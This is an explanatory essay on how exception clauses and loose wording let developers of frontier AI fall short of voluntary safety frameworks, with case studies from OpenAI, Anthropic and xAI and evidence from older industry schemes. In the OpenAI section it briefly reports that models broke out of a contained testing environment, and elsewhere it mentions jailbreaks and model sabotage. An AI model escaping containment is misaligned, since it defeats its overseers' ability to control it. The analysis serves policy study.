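# Exceptions and partial compliance in voluntary AI safety frameworks

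## What an exception is and why voluntary frameworks have them

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of safety requirements that an AI developer writes for itself or chooses to adopt. A requirement is a statement that someone can judge met or not met, such as "outside testers examine each new model before release" or "the company keeps a log of incidents". Sometimes a developer cannot meet a requirement, or claims that it cannot, and drafters often allow for this with phrases such as "where feasible" or "where practicable". An exception is permission, under the framework's own rules, not to meet a requirement that applies.

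A framework is voluntary when developers choose to take on its requirements, but those requirements can later gain legal force. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2021) explain in their joint drafting rules that a standard imposes no obligation by itself, although a law or contract can create one by referring to it. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

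### Four kinds of framework

In a company framework, a developer typically sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for, the level at which each becomes worrying, and the safeguards it will then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these documents, the earliest from September 2023. In one of them, the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

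A joint pledge is a text, often short, that several companies sign together. On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have a board committee oversee all this. The Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The six companies added deadlines in December, promising to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*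 (2026), a report of a White House statement by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

Codes of practice tend to be more detailed, and they often accompany a law. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accompanies the EU AI Act, and developers choose whether to sign it. Under one of its measures, which METR quotes, signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk for each serious danger they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

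Finally, some standards are certifiable, meaning that an independent body can assess an organisation against them and issue a certificate. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, which is roughly the set of policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. BSI, a British certification body, advertises accredited certification to the standard on its page *ISO/IEC 42001*. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not whether any particular model is safe.

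### Shall, should and may

How far a developer can depart from a sentence in a framework depends a good deal on the verb. The best-known definitions of such verbs are in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a memo for writers of internet specifications that engineers usually cite as RFC 2119. "Must" and "shall" mark an absolute requirement, and "may" marks something optional. "Should" means that "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item", provided that the implementer first understands and weighs the full implications.

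That definition does not require implementers to tell anyone when they ignore an item. They judge for themselves whether their reasons are valid, and they need not write them down. Bradner warned that skipping a "must" or a "should" can affect security in very subtle ways, and he urged drafters to explain those effects because most implementers will have missed the discussions that produced the rule. The warning applies fairly directly to AI safety, since a developer that wants to skip a test may not know which failure the test was meant to catch.

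ISO/IEC distinguish "shall" from "should" by how each affects conformance, which means meeting the requirements of a standard or framework. A "shall" sentence contains objectively verifiable criteria, and anyone who deviates from them loses the right to claim conformance. Recommendations use "should", and a developer can ignore all of them and still conform. An exception is therefore useful only for a "shall", and it has to be in the standard's own text, since a developer that excuses itself has deviated.

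The meaning of "must" varies between standards bodies. It is the strongest word in Bradner's list, but in an ISO or IEC standard it marks a constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national statute, and does not create a requirement. OASIS, a consortium that publishes software standards, treats only the upper-case "MUST" as binding in its specifications and reads the lower-case word as a statement of purpose.

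Companies that write their own AI frameworks mostly use looser wording than this. In the passages that METR collects, Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon writes that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards", and xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". By Bradner's definitions, xAI promises nothing with that phrase, though the company might not have chosen the verb that carefully. Amazon's "appropriate safeguards" looks like the kind of subjective phrase that ISO/IEC forbid drafters to use, such as "sufficiently strong" or "of adequate strength". If nobody can tell whether a developer has met a commitment, the developer will never need an exception to it.

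"Where feasible" has a similar weakness when it qualifies a "shall", because the sentence looks binding but already contains an exception. A requirement is infeasible if the developer cannot achieve it under the test that the framework sets, and if the framework sets no test, the word has no fixed meaning. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends that outsiders repeat a developer's safety tests "where feasible". Full repetition may not be feasible, it explains, because the techniques may reveal sensitive information, depend on company secrets, or run on infrastructure that the company cannot securely share. Those are serious reasons, but the Forum is describing current practice and says that prescribed standards do not yet exist. A drafter who copied its phrase into a standard would still have to decide how much secrecy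 or expense makes a test infeasible.

### Exceptions and their neighbours

Developers, auditors and journalists can easily confuse an exception with four other things, and each confusion flatters or maligns somebody.

Some requirements are **not applicable** to a particular developer. Suppose a framework requires developers to run certain tests before publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has nothing to test under this rule. It doesn't need permission to skip the tests, and it only has to explain that it isn't publishing the weights.

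With an **exception**, the requirement does apply. Suppose a framework requires an outside laboratory to repeat all of the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, but some of the testing equipment cannot safely leave the company. If the framework has a clause for such cases, the developer can invoke it and offer a substitute measure that serves the same purpose, such as letting the outsiders review the design of the tests. Such a review has some value, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that it cannot catch errors in how the developer ran the tests. A careful developer would record the exception in an exception register, which lists every exception in force with its reason, substitute measure, approver and end date.

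An **unmet requirement** is one that applies to a developer that has neither met it nor obtained a valid exception. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. Publishing a framework was probably an unmet requirement for those companies, unless something in the pledge excused them.

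**Redaction** means withholding information from a published document. It limits what outsiders see, even if the developer has done all the required work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian counterpart's case for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold material such as biological or cyber datasets, which could help an attacker or leak into the training data of later models. A developer that redacts in this way needs an exception only if its framework requires it to publish the withheld material.

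A **change to the framework** removes or rewrites a requirement. All twelve company policies in METR's survey, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, contain terms for updating. Developers often have good reasons to make changes, since they learn more about the risks. But a company writes its own framework and is the only party bound by it, so a developer that expects to miss a testing deadline can move the deadline. Its register then lists no exception, and its auditor finds no unmet requirement. Readers will notice the change only if they compare the old and new versions.

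### Why drafters allow exceptions at all

A developer can leave a voluntary scheme, or decline to join, without legal penalty. If the drafters write strict rules, developers that cannot meet them may stay away, and the rules then bind only those that would have behaved well anyway. But if the drafters make the rules loose enough for everyone to join, outsiders learn almost nothing from a developer's membership.

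There is decent evidence that knowing a company has a safety framework can reveal little about its commitments, including whether it has promised to halt development or deployment under any conditions. METR checked twelve company policies for nine common elements and found only three in every policy: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and terms for updating. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven address the need to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

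Keeping a framework's terms secret has the same effect as making them loose. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that the federal government would vet the most advanced systems under the scheme for national security risks for up to a month before release. Three months later ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework behind the order. As long as the terms are confidential, the public learns very little from knowing that a developer takes part.

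The claim that strict rules drive developers out is more of an inference. Several prominent executives attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the Accord, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). This shows that joining was optional, but it is poor evidence about the effect of strictness, because the Accord was hardly strict. It is not legally enforceable, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The inference is still reasonable, because a company that expects to fail publicly under a scheme has an obvious motive to stay out of it.

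Drafters can also delete or weaken a requirement that some developers will fail. ISO/IEC tell drafters to leave out any requirement that nobody can verify. If drafters weaken "shall" to "should", a developer may depart from the requirement without telling anyone. Exceptions are meant to improve on both options by keeping the "shall". Most developers meet the requirement, and one that cannot must ask for an exception, give its reason and offer a substitute. When done well, this keeps the developer in the scheme and lets outsiders see exactly where the developer falls short.

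Frameworks also have exceptions because testing AI models is a young discipline, and a drafter may require something that nobody can yet do. NIST, the American standards agency, acknowledges in its outline for a standard on AI testing that some characteristics may be testable in theory but infeasible to address in practice. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models, so a developer willing to be tested may find nobody free to run the test. Safety requirements can also conflict. For example, a full account of how a company's safeguards work helps a reviewer judge them but would also help an attacker.

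This assumes that exceptions are hard enough to get. If a developer can grant itself one at will, its requirements are effectively recommendations, though departing from them takes more paperwork.

### An invented example

In a fictitious example, an assessor checks a developer against a testing standard with 40 requirements and finds the following.

| Status | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
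| Met | 34 | The developer does what the standard requires |
| Not applicable | 3 | The developer does not have the thing that the requirement concerns |
| Excepted | 2 | Exception A (time for outside testers) and Exception B (publication of biological test results) |
| Unmet | 1 | An incident log |

The developer meets 34 of the 37 requirements that apply to it. This is partial conformance, which means meeting some but not all applicable requirements, whether or not the developer has exceptions for the rest. The developer will presumably want to tell customers and the public how it did, and the sentence or label it uses is its conformance statement. Under ISO/IEC's definition of a requirement, the missing log alone would make "We meet the standard" false.

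Exception A concerns testing time. Under the standard, outside testers were to have 20 working days of access to the model before release. They did some testing but got only 8 days, 40 per cent of the time owed to them. The 20-day figure is invented but reasonable, since it is about four weeks, close to the upper limit of a month in the American vetting scheme of June 2026.

Exception B concerns publication. The developer ran its biological tests but withheld the full results from the public. The standard requires full publication, so the developer needed permission to withhold them. If the standard required only the tests, this would be an ordinary redaction. Unlike an exception requested for lack of time, this one rests on safety. The developer is able to publish but argues that doing so would be dangerous because the details might help someone make a weapon.

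The developer never kept the incident log and did not ask for an exception. It is hard to see how it could have justified one, since keeping a log takes no rare expertise and reveals no secrets.

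## How exception clauses become a way out

The developer in the invented example met 34 of its 37 applicable requirements. If the standard were worded differently, the developer could claim full compliance without doing any more work. Suppose the standard asked for 20 days of outside testing "where practicable". The developer could decide that only 8 days were practicable, and Exception A would become a met requirement. Suppose the developer had to publish its biological test results only if its competitors published theirs. If they didn't, the requirement would not apply and Exception B would disappear. If the developer had written the standard itself, it could also delete the requirement to keep an incident log. Its exception register would then be empty, and it would meet 35 of 35 applicable requirements.

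AI safety frameworks contain undefined qualifiers and conditions about competitors, and developers rewrite their own rules before those rules constrain them. Developers give reasons for these choices, and some of the reasons are good.

### Qualifiers that the developer judges for itself

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation (such as election interference); and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down). OpenAI grades most of these risks in tiers from 1 to 3. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model helps attackers with public information or known methods, while a Tier 3 model can, for example, find and exploit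 unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI writes that it uses these tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable".

OpenAI defines neither adjective. It also makes no promise to record or announce the cases in which it leaves the tiers out.

Such a phrase can be used honestly. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so grading a model's nuclear risk may well be impracticable for a company. OpenAI has also not yet written any tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

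In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by not following this framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, did not mention the tiers. OpenAI instead assessed the models under an older company policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. This gap was awkward for OpenAI, which had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment.

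OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way when it published the newer one, so the answer was not new in September. But OpenAI also designates the newer document as its official framework under the California law, which makes it hard to treat that document as only commentary on the Preparedness Framework.

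This reply does not rely on "where appropriate and practicable". The phrase would have excused the missing tiers for harmful manipulation, since there are no tiers to assign. It is hard to see how it would have excused them for cyber offence. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest rating under the Preparedness Framework, so it had enough evidence to place the model on a scale. Loss of control falls somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI has written three tiers for it and calls them largely exploratory, but it also states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm in this category. A developer can publish a rough estimate with a warning.

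The qualifier also covers only one sentence. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI writes, without any qualifier, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Reviewing the tiers would be difficult without forming some view of which one the model is in.

OpenAI's best defence is probably that it never plainly promised to publish the tiers. Forlini describes a commitment to assign each new model a tier in each category, which is firmer than OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI promises to publish "details" of its assessments at launch, and a system card without tiers still contains details. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, judged them impracticable, or not done the work. Under the present wording, outsiders cannot tell which happened. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation.

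An ambiguous term, like a qualifier, can give a company a way out of a commitment. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that it believed the model lacked this ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the wording of its policy was "ambiguous" and said that it had tried to clarify the intent in the new model's safety report.

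Critics did not accept OpenAI's clarification. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him, according to Fortune. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI may have been right about what its drafters meant. But it published the clarification alongside the model that benefited from it, so outsiders could not object to that reading before the release.

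The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a written procedure for handling unintended ambiguity. The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide what the text meant, and the company would aim to clarify it in the next update. This is better than improvising, but Anthropic still resolves every doubt about its own promises.

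The Midas Project sees a consistent pattern of companies setting aside safety commitments when they conflict with shipping a model. But the group tracks changes and violations, so its record is a poor guide to how often companies delay a release to keep a commitment.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer may be able to meet a requirement but fear that doing so would let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic has dealt with this problem in several ways since it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The early versions grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of a higher level.

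The original policy had a narrow escape clause. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened the clause considerably. Under version 2.2, in May 2025, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or came close, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

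A second unguarded model may not help attackers much if they can already use another company's, but every developer can make this argument in turn. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and a second lowers its own safeguards in response. A third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. If the first company later repairs its safeguards, the other two can still cite each other. Each step is reasonable for the company that takes it, but the industry ends up with weaker safeguards than any of the later companies wanted.

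Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, lists both for four levels of capability, roughly as shown in the table below. The ASL-3 protections are the safeguards Anthropic already uses against chemical and biological misuse. Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND, would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level adversaries.

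| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or stronger | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons of this kind | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, with security near RAND Level 4 |
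| Carry out sabotage while people rely on them heavily | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Security research, central logs, alignment tests, better attack testing, and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and dangerous goals in the models |

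The right-hand column contains recommendations, as ISO/IEC defines the term, so Anthropic could fall short of all of them and still conform to its own policy. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. But it promises to discuss in its public Risk Reports whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting the recommended standard. Readers should be able to see a shortfall, although the policy does not oblige Anthropic to fix it.

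An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, and it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

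Anthropic's promise to delay does not cover the case that worries it most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix does not cover, but nobody could check whether it had strongly considered a pause.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has also changed its default. It used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors were careless. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors are careful or far behind. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Without that information, it would have kept the strict safeguards under the old policy, but now it keeps the lighter ones. An auditor would also struggle to get the information, because the companies that have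 it did not hire the auditor.

### Changing the rule before it applies

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic narrowed a rule about insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights.

Anthropic widened an exception in its ASL-3 security standard in 2025. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 31 March, Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk and left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, effective 14 May, it promised controls only against "basic" insider risk, which it defined as risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had lasting access to those systems, or could request temporary access, now counted as a sophisticated insider and fell outside the standard.

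A reader of only the main text would have missed the change, because both versions list "internal employees" among the threats the standard covers and put the exclusion in a footnote to those words. After the change, the footnote excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic (2026) dates its first use of the ASL-3 safeguards to May 2025, and version 2.2 still describes the weaker ASL-2 standard as the default for all the company's models. Anthropic therefore seems to have narrowed the rule at most 17 days before it first had to comply.

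Anthropic recorded the change in its public log and gave reasons. The weapons threat that concerned it at this level involves many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards for any kind of request, than through theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic saw the danger mostly in sabotage by the models themselves, which does not require theft.

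The point about numbers is weak because a single employee could steal the weights and publish them, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks are the more likely route. But it called the stronger protection unwarranted rather than infeasible, and outsiders can't know whether it would have reached that view if the protection had been easy to provide.

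The episode is odd because Anthropic already had a decent exception procedure. In both versions, if it could not meet the ASL-3 standard at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve these measures and share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, for a failure of security, delete its weights. Once Anthropic had narrowed the rule, it did not need to use this procedure for insiders with access.

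A much bigger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's general public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The natural reading of that commitment was that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide the safeguards, and version 2.1 explicitly promised to pause training in that case.

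Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. Tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, so it often could not say whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It added in the policy itself that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

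These reasons are serious, but they are hard to reconcile with version 2.1, written eleven months earlier, in which Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", even though it had yet to define some of them. The log is also less helpful here than it was on insiders. Its entry for version 3.0 describes a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the company's announcement, which does not mention the pause commitment. However, the new policy's introduction discusses pausing, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change, so Anthropic did not exactly hide it.

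Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and then warmed to it. They see three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, and so fallen behind.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.
- It could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and added other measures, such as the Risk Reports.

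They prefer the last of these because they think honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they note that the company did not lower any existing safeguards.

This is a good argument against promises that nobody intends to keep. A false promise misleads customers and governments, and it may discourage them from demanding something better. But the argument assumes that the constraint is real. Anthropic predicts that it would fall behind and that the world would be less safe as a result, and it benefits from those predictions. Williams and Freund also leave out a fourth option, which is to keep the commitment and let someone else decide when the exception applies. Anthropic has partly done this by requiring both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a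 comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

The two authors worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. This is plausible because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. It would be hard to prove, since a company that weakens its commitments need not say whom it is copying. In May 2026, OpenAI still wrote that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

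### How loose the frameworks are overall

The wording of a few clauses at two companies might not be typical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, taken from a proposal that adapts risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a company could score from 0 per cent (no mention in its framework) to 100 per cent. Two researchers made the first ratings and two others reviewed them all.

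Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20.

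The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark from industries with decades of practice, and they concede that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They rated only what companies had written, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a brief framework. They disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores do not reflect the February 2026 changes to Anthropic's policy, because they rated version 2.2.

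The 54 per cent figure is the most useful one for exceptions. If one company has committed to a measure, another will find it harder to claim that nobody could reasonably do so. But such a commitment is only moderate evidence of feasibility, because writing it is much easier than meeting it, and a small company may not be able to afford what a large one can.

Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores for discretionary language. They found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pauses in development. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers think could let standards weaken collectively. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable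 meaning.

Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. They mention xAI, whose draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. The draft was never binding, and xAI may have removed the thresholds for a reason unrelated to Grok 4, but readers have no way to find out.

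A log helps readers notice when a company weakens a commitment, but it won't prevent the company from doing so. Anthropic weakened its protection against insiders even though it logged the change and gave a short explanation that anyone can dispute.

### A test for exception clauses

A bounded exception is one with limits that somebody other than the developer can check. Five questions will usually distinguish it from a way out:

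1. Can an outsider tell from the text when the exception applies?
2. Does anyone who does not benefit from the exception have to approve it?
3. Must the developer do something else that serves the same purpose?
4. Must the developer disclose that it is using the exception?
5. Does the exception end at a date or on a stated event?

The first question matters most because people can't check an exception's approval or end if they can't tell when it applies. The table applies the questions to three of the clauses above.

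| Question | OpenAI: tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Anthropic 2.2: lower safeguards if a competitor lacks them | Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2: interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | No | Partly, but it needs facts about competitors | Mostly: the model needs ASL-3 safeguards and the company cannot provide them at once |
| Independent approval | None stated | The board approves policy changes after consulting the Trust | No: two company officers approve, then inform the board and the Trust |
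| Substitute measure | None stated | Only advocacy for regulation | Yes, with the same level of assurance |
| Disclosure | None stated | Acknowledgement of the overall risk | To the board and the Trust |
| End | None stated | None stated | When the full safeguards are in place |

Anthropic's interim measures come closest to a bounded exception. They would be better if someone outside management had to approve them and if the public were told when they were used. OpenAI's qualifier meets none of the criteria for a bounded exception, though OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving out some of the tiers.

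A reader can test a rule change by applying the old text to what the developer does now. If the developer would have needed an exception, the same five questions apply to the change. Anthropic's new rule on insiders had a clear scope, board approval and a public explanation, but no substitute measure or end date.

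## Deciding which requirements may have exceptions

A drafter who distrusts exception clauses could leave them out. This would prevent disputes over what "practicable" means, but the drafter would need another way to deal with developers that cannot meet a requirement.

### Whether to allow exceptions at all

The main argument for allowing no exceptions is that the people who approve them will make mistakes. A developer that wants an exception knows far more about its own systems than the approver does, and it may lose a lot of money if the request is refused. Nearly all the mistakes will favour developers, because no company applies to have its requirements tightened. If a standard has no exceptions, an auditor only has to check whether the developer met each requirement, and customers know what conformance means. Drafters also have to be more careful, because they can't rely on exceptions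 to make up for unrealistic requirements.

However, a standard without exceptions may need weaker requirements for everyone. In the invented example, the drafter might cut outside testers' access from 20 working days to five, which almost any developer could manage. Developers that would have given 20 days could then give five and still conform.

If the drafter allows exceptions but makes developers explain them publicly, the drafter can keep the 20-day requirement. The drafter can also learn from the explanations. If six out of ten developers ask for the same exception because they cannot find testers, the drafter learns that testers are scarce, and a government or foundation could pay to train more. But explanations do little good unless someone competent reads them and can impose consequences on developers whose reasons are poor.

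Drafters can avoid some exceptions by stating what a developer must achieve and leaving the method open. Exception B in the example arose because the standard required full publication of biological test results, presumably so that outsiders could check the tests. The standard could instead require the developer to show the full results to qualified reviewers and publish everything that would not help an attacker. The developer could then withhold the dangerous details from the public without needing an exception.

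This works only if someone can tell whether the developer has achieved the outcome. "Release no model that makes a catastrophe more likely" is a good aim, but Anthropic found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. If nobody can measure the outcome, the developer has as much discretion as it would under a requirement qualified by "where feasible".

### Evidence from older voluntary schemes

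The main danger of letting developers excuse themselves from requirements is that nobody checks what they do. The best-known studies of voluntary schemes show what can happen when companies join a scheme without such checks, though these studies did not test exception clauses.

The American chemical industry created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in results signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. A decade later, one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

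The codes were loose enough that members hardly needed exceptions. One code required companies to keep reducing waste and releases but did not say by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They took the figures from a federal register to which factories must report their releases, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms. 130 of those firms were members in 1990, and 160 were in 1996.

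Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain, because it loses statistical significance when the analysis allows for fixed differences between firms, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that membership did harm and are more confident that it did not help. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, and members' emissions fell too, but no faster than non-members'.

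Later work on pollution was more critical. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for which companies chose to join Responsible Care. They estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The programme does seem to have reduced accidents at members' plants in the same period, although estimates of the reduction vary widely, so it was probably not purely symbolic.

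ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, did better. Companies can declare their own conformance, but ISO strongly encourages certification by an outside auditor. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of the law by about 25 days a year.

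That estimate depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a gap of only about four days a year. The rest of the estimated effect comes from adjusting for which facilities chose to join, such as those that inspectors visited often. The adjustment may well be right, and the result held under several other specifications. But the study measured compliance over 2000 and 2001 and counted any facility certified by the end of that period, so it may attribute to certification some good behaviour that came before it.

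Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits made the difference, but they call this explanation a conjecture. The managers and regulators they interviewed often said that audits discouraged shirking. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, an evaluation covering thousands of American factories, also found that ISO 14001 attracted cleaner companies and improved them further, and suggested that independent verification was the reason.

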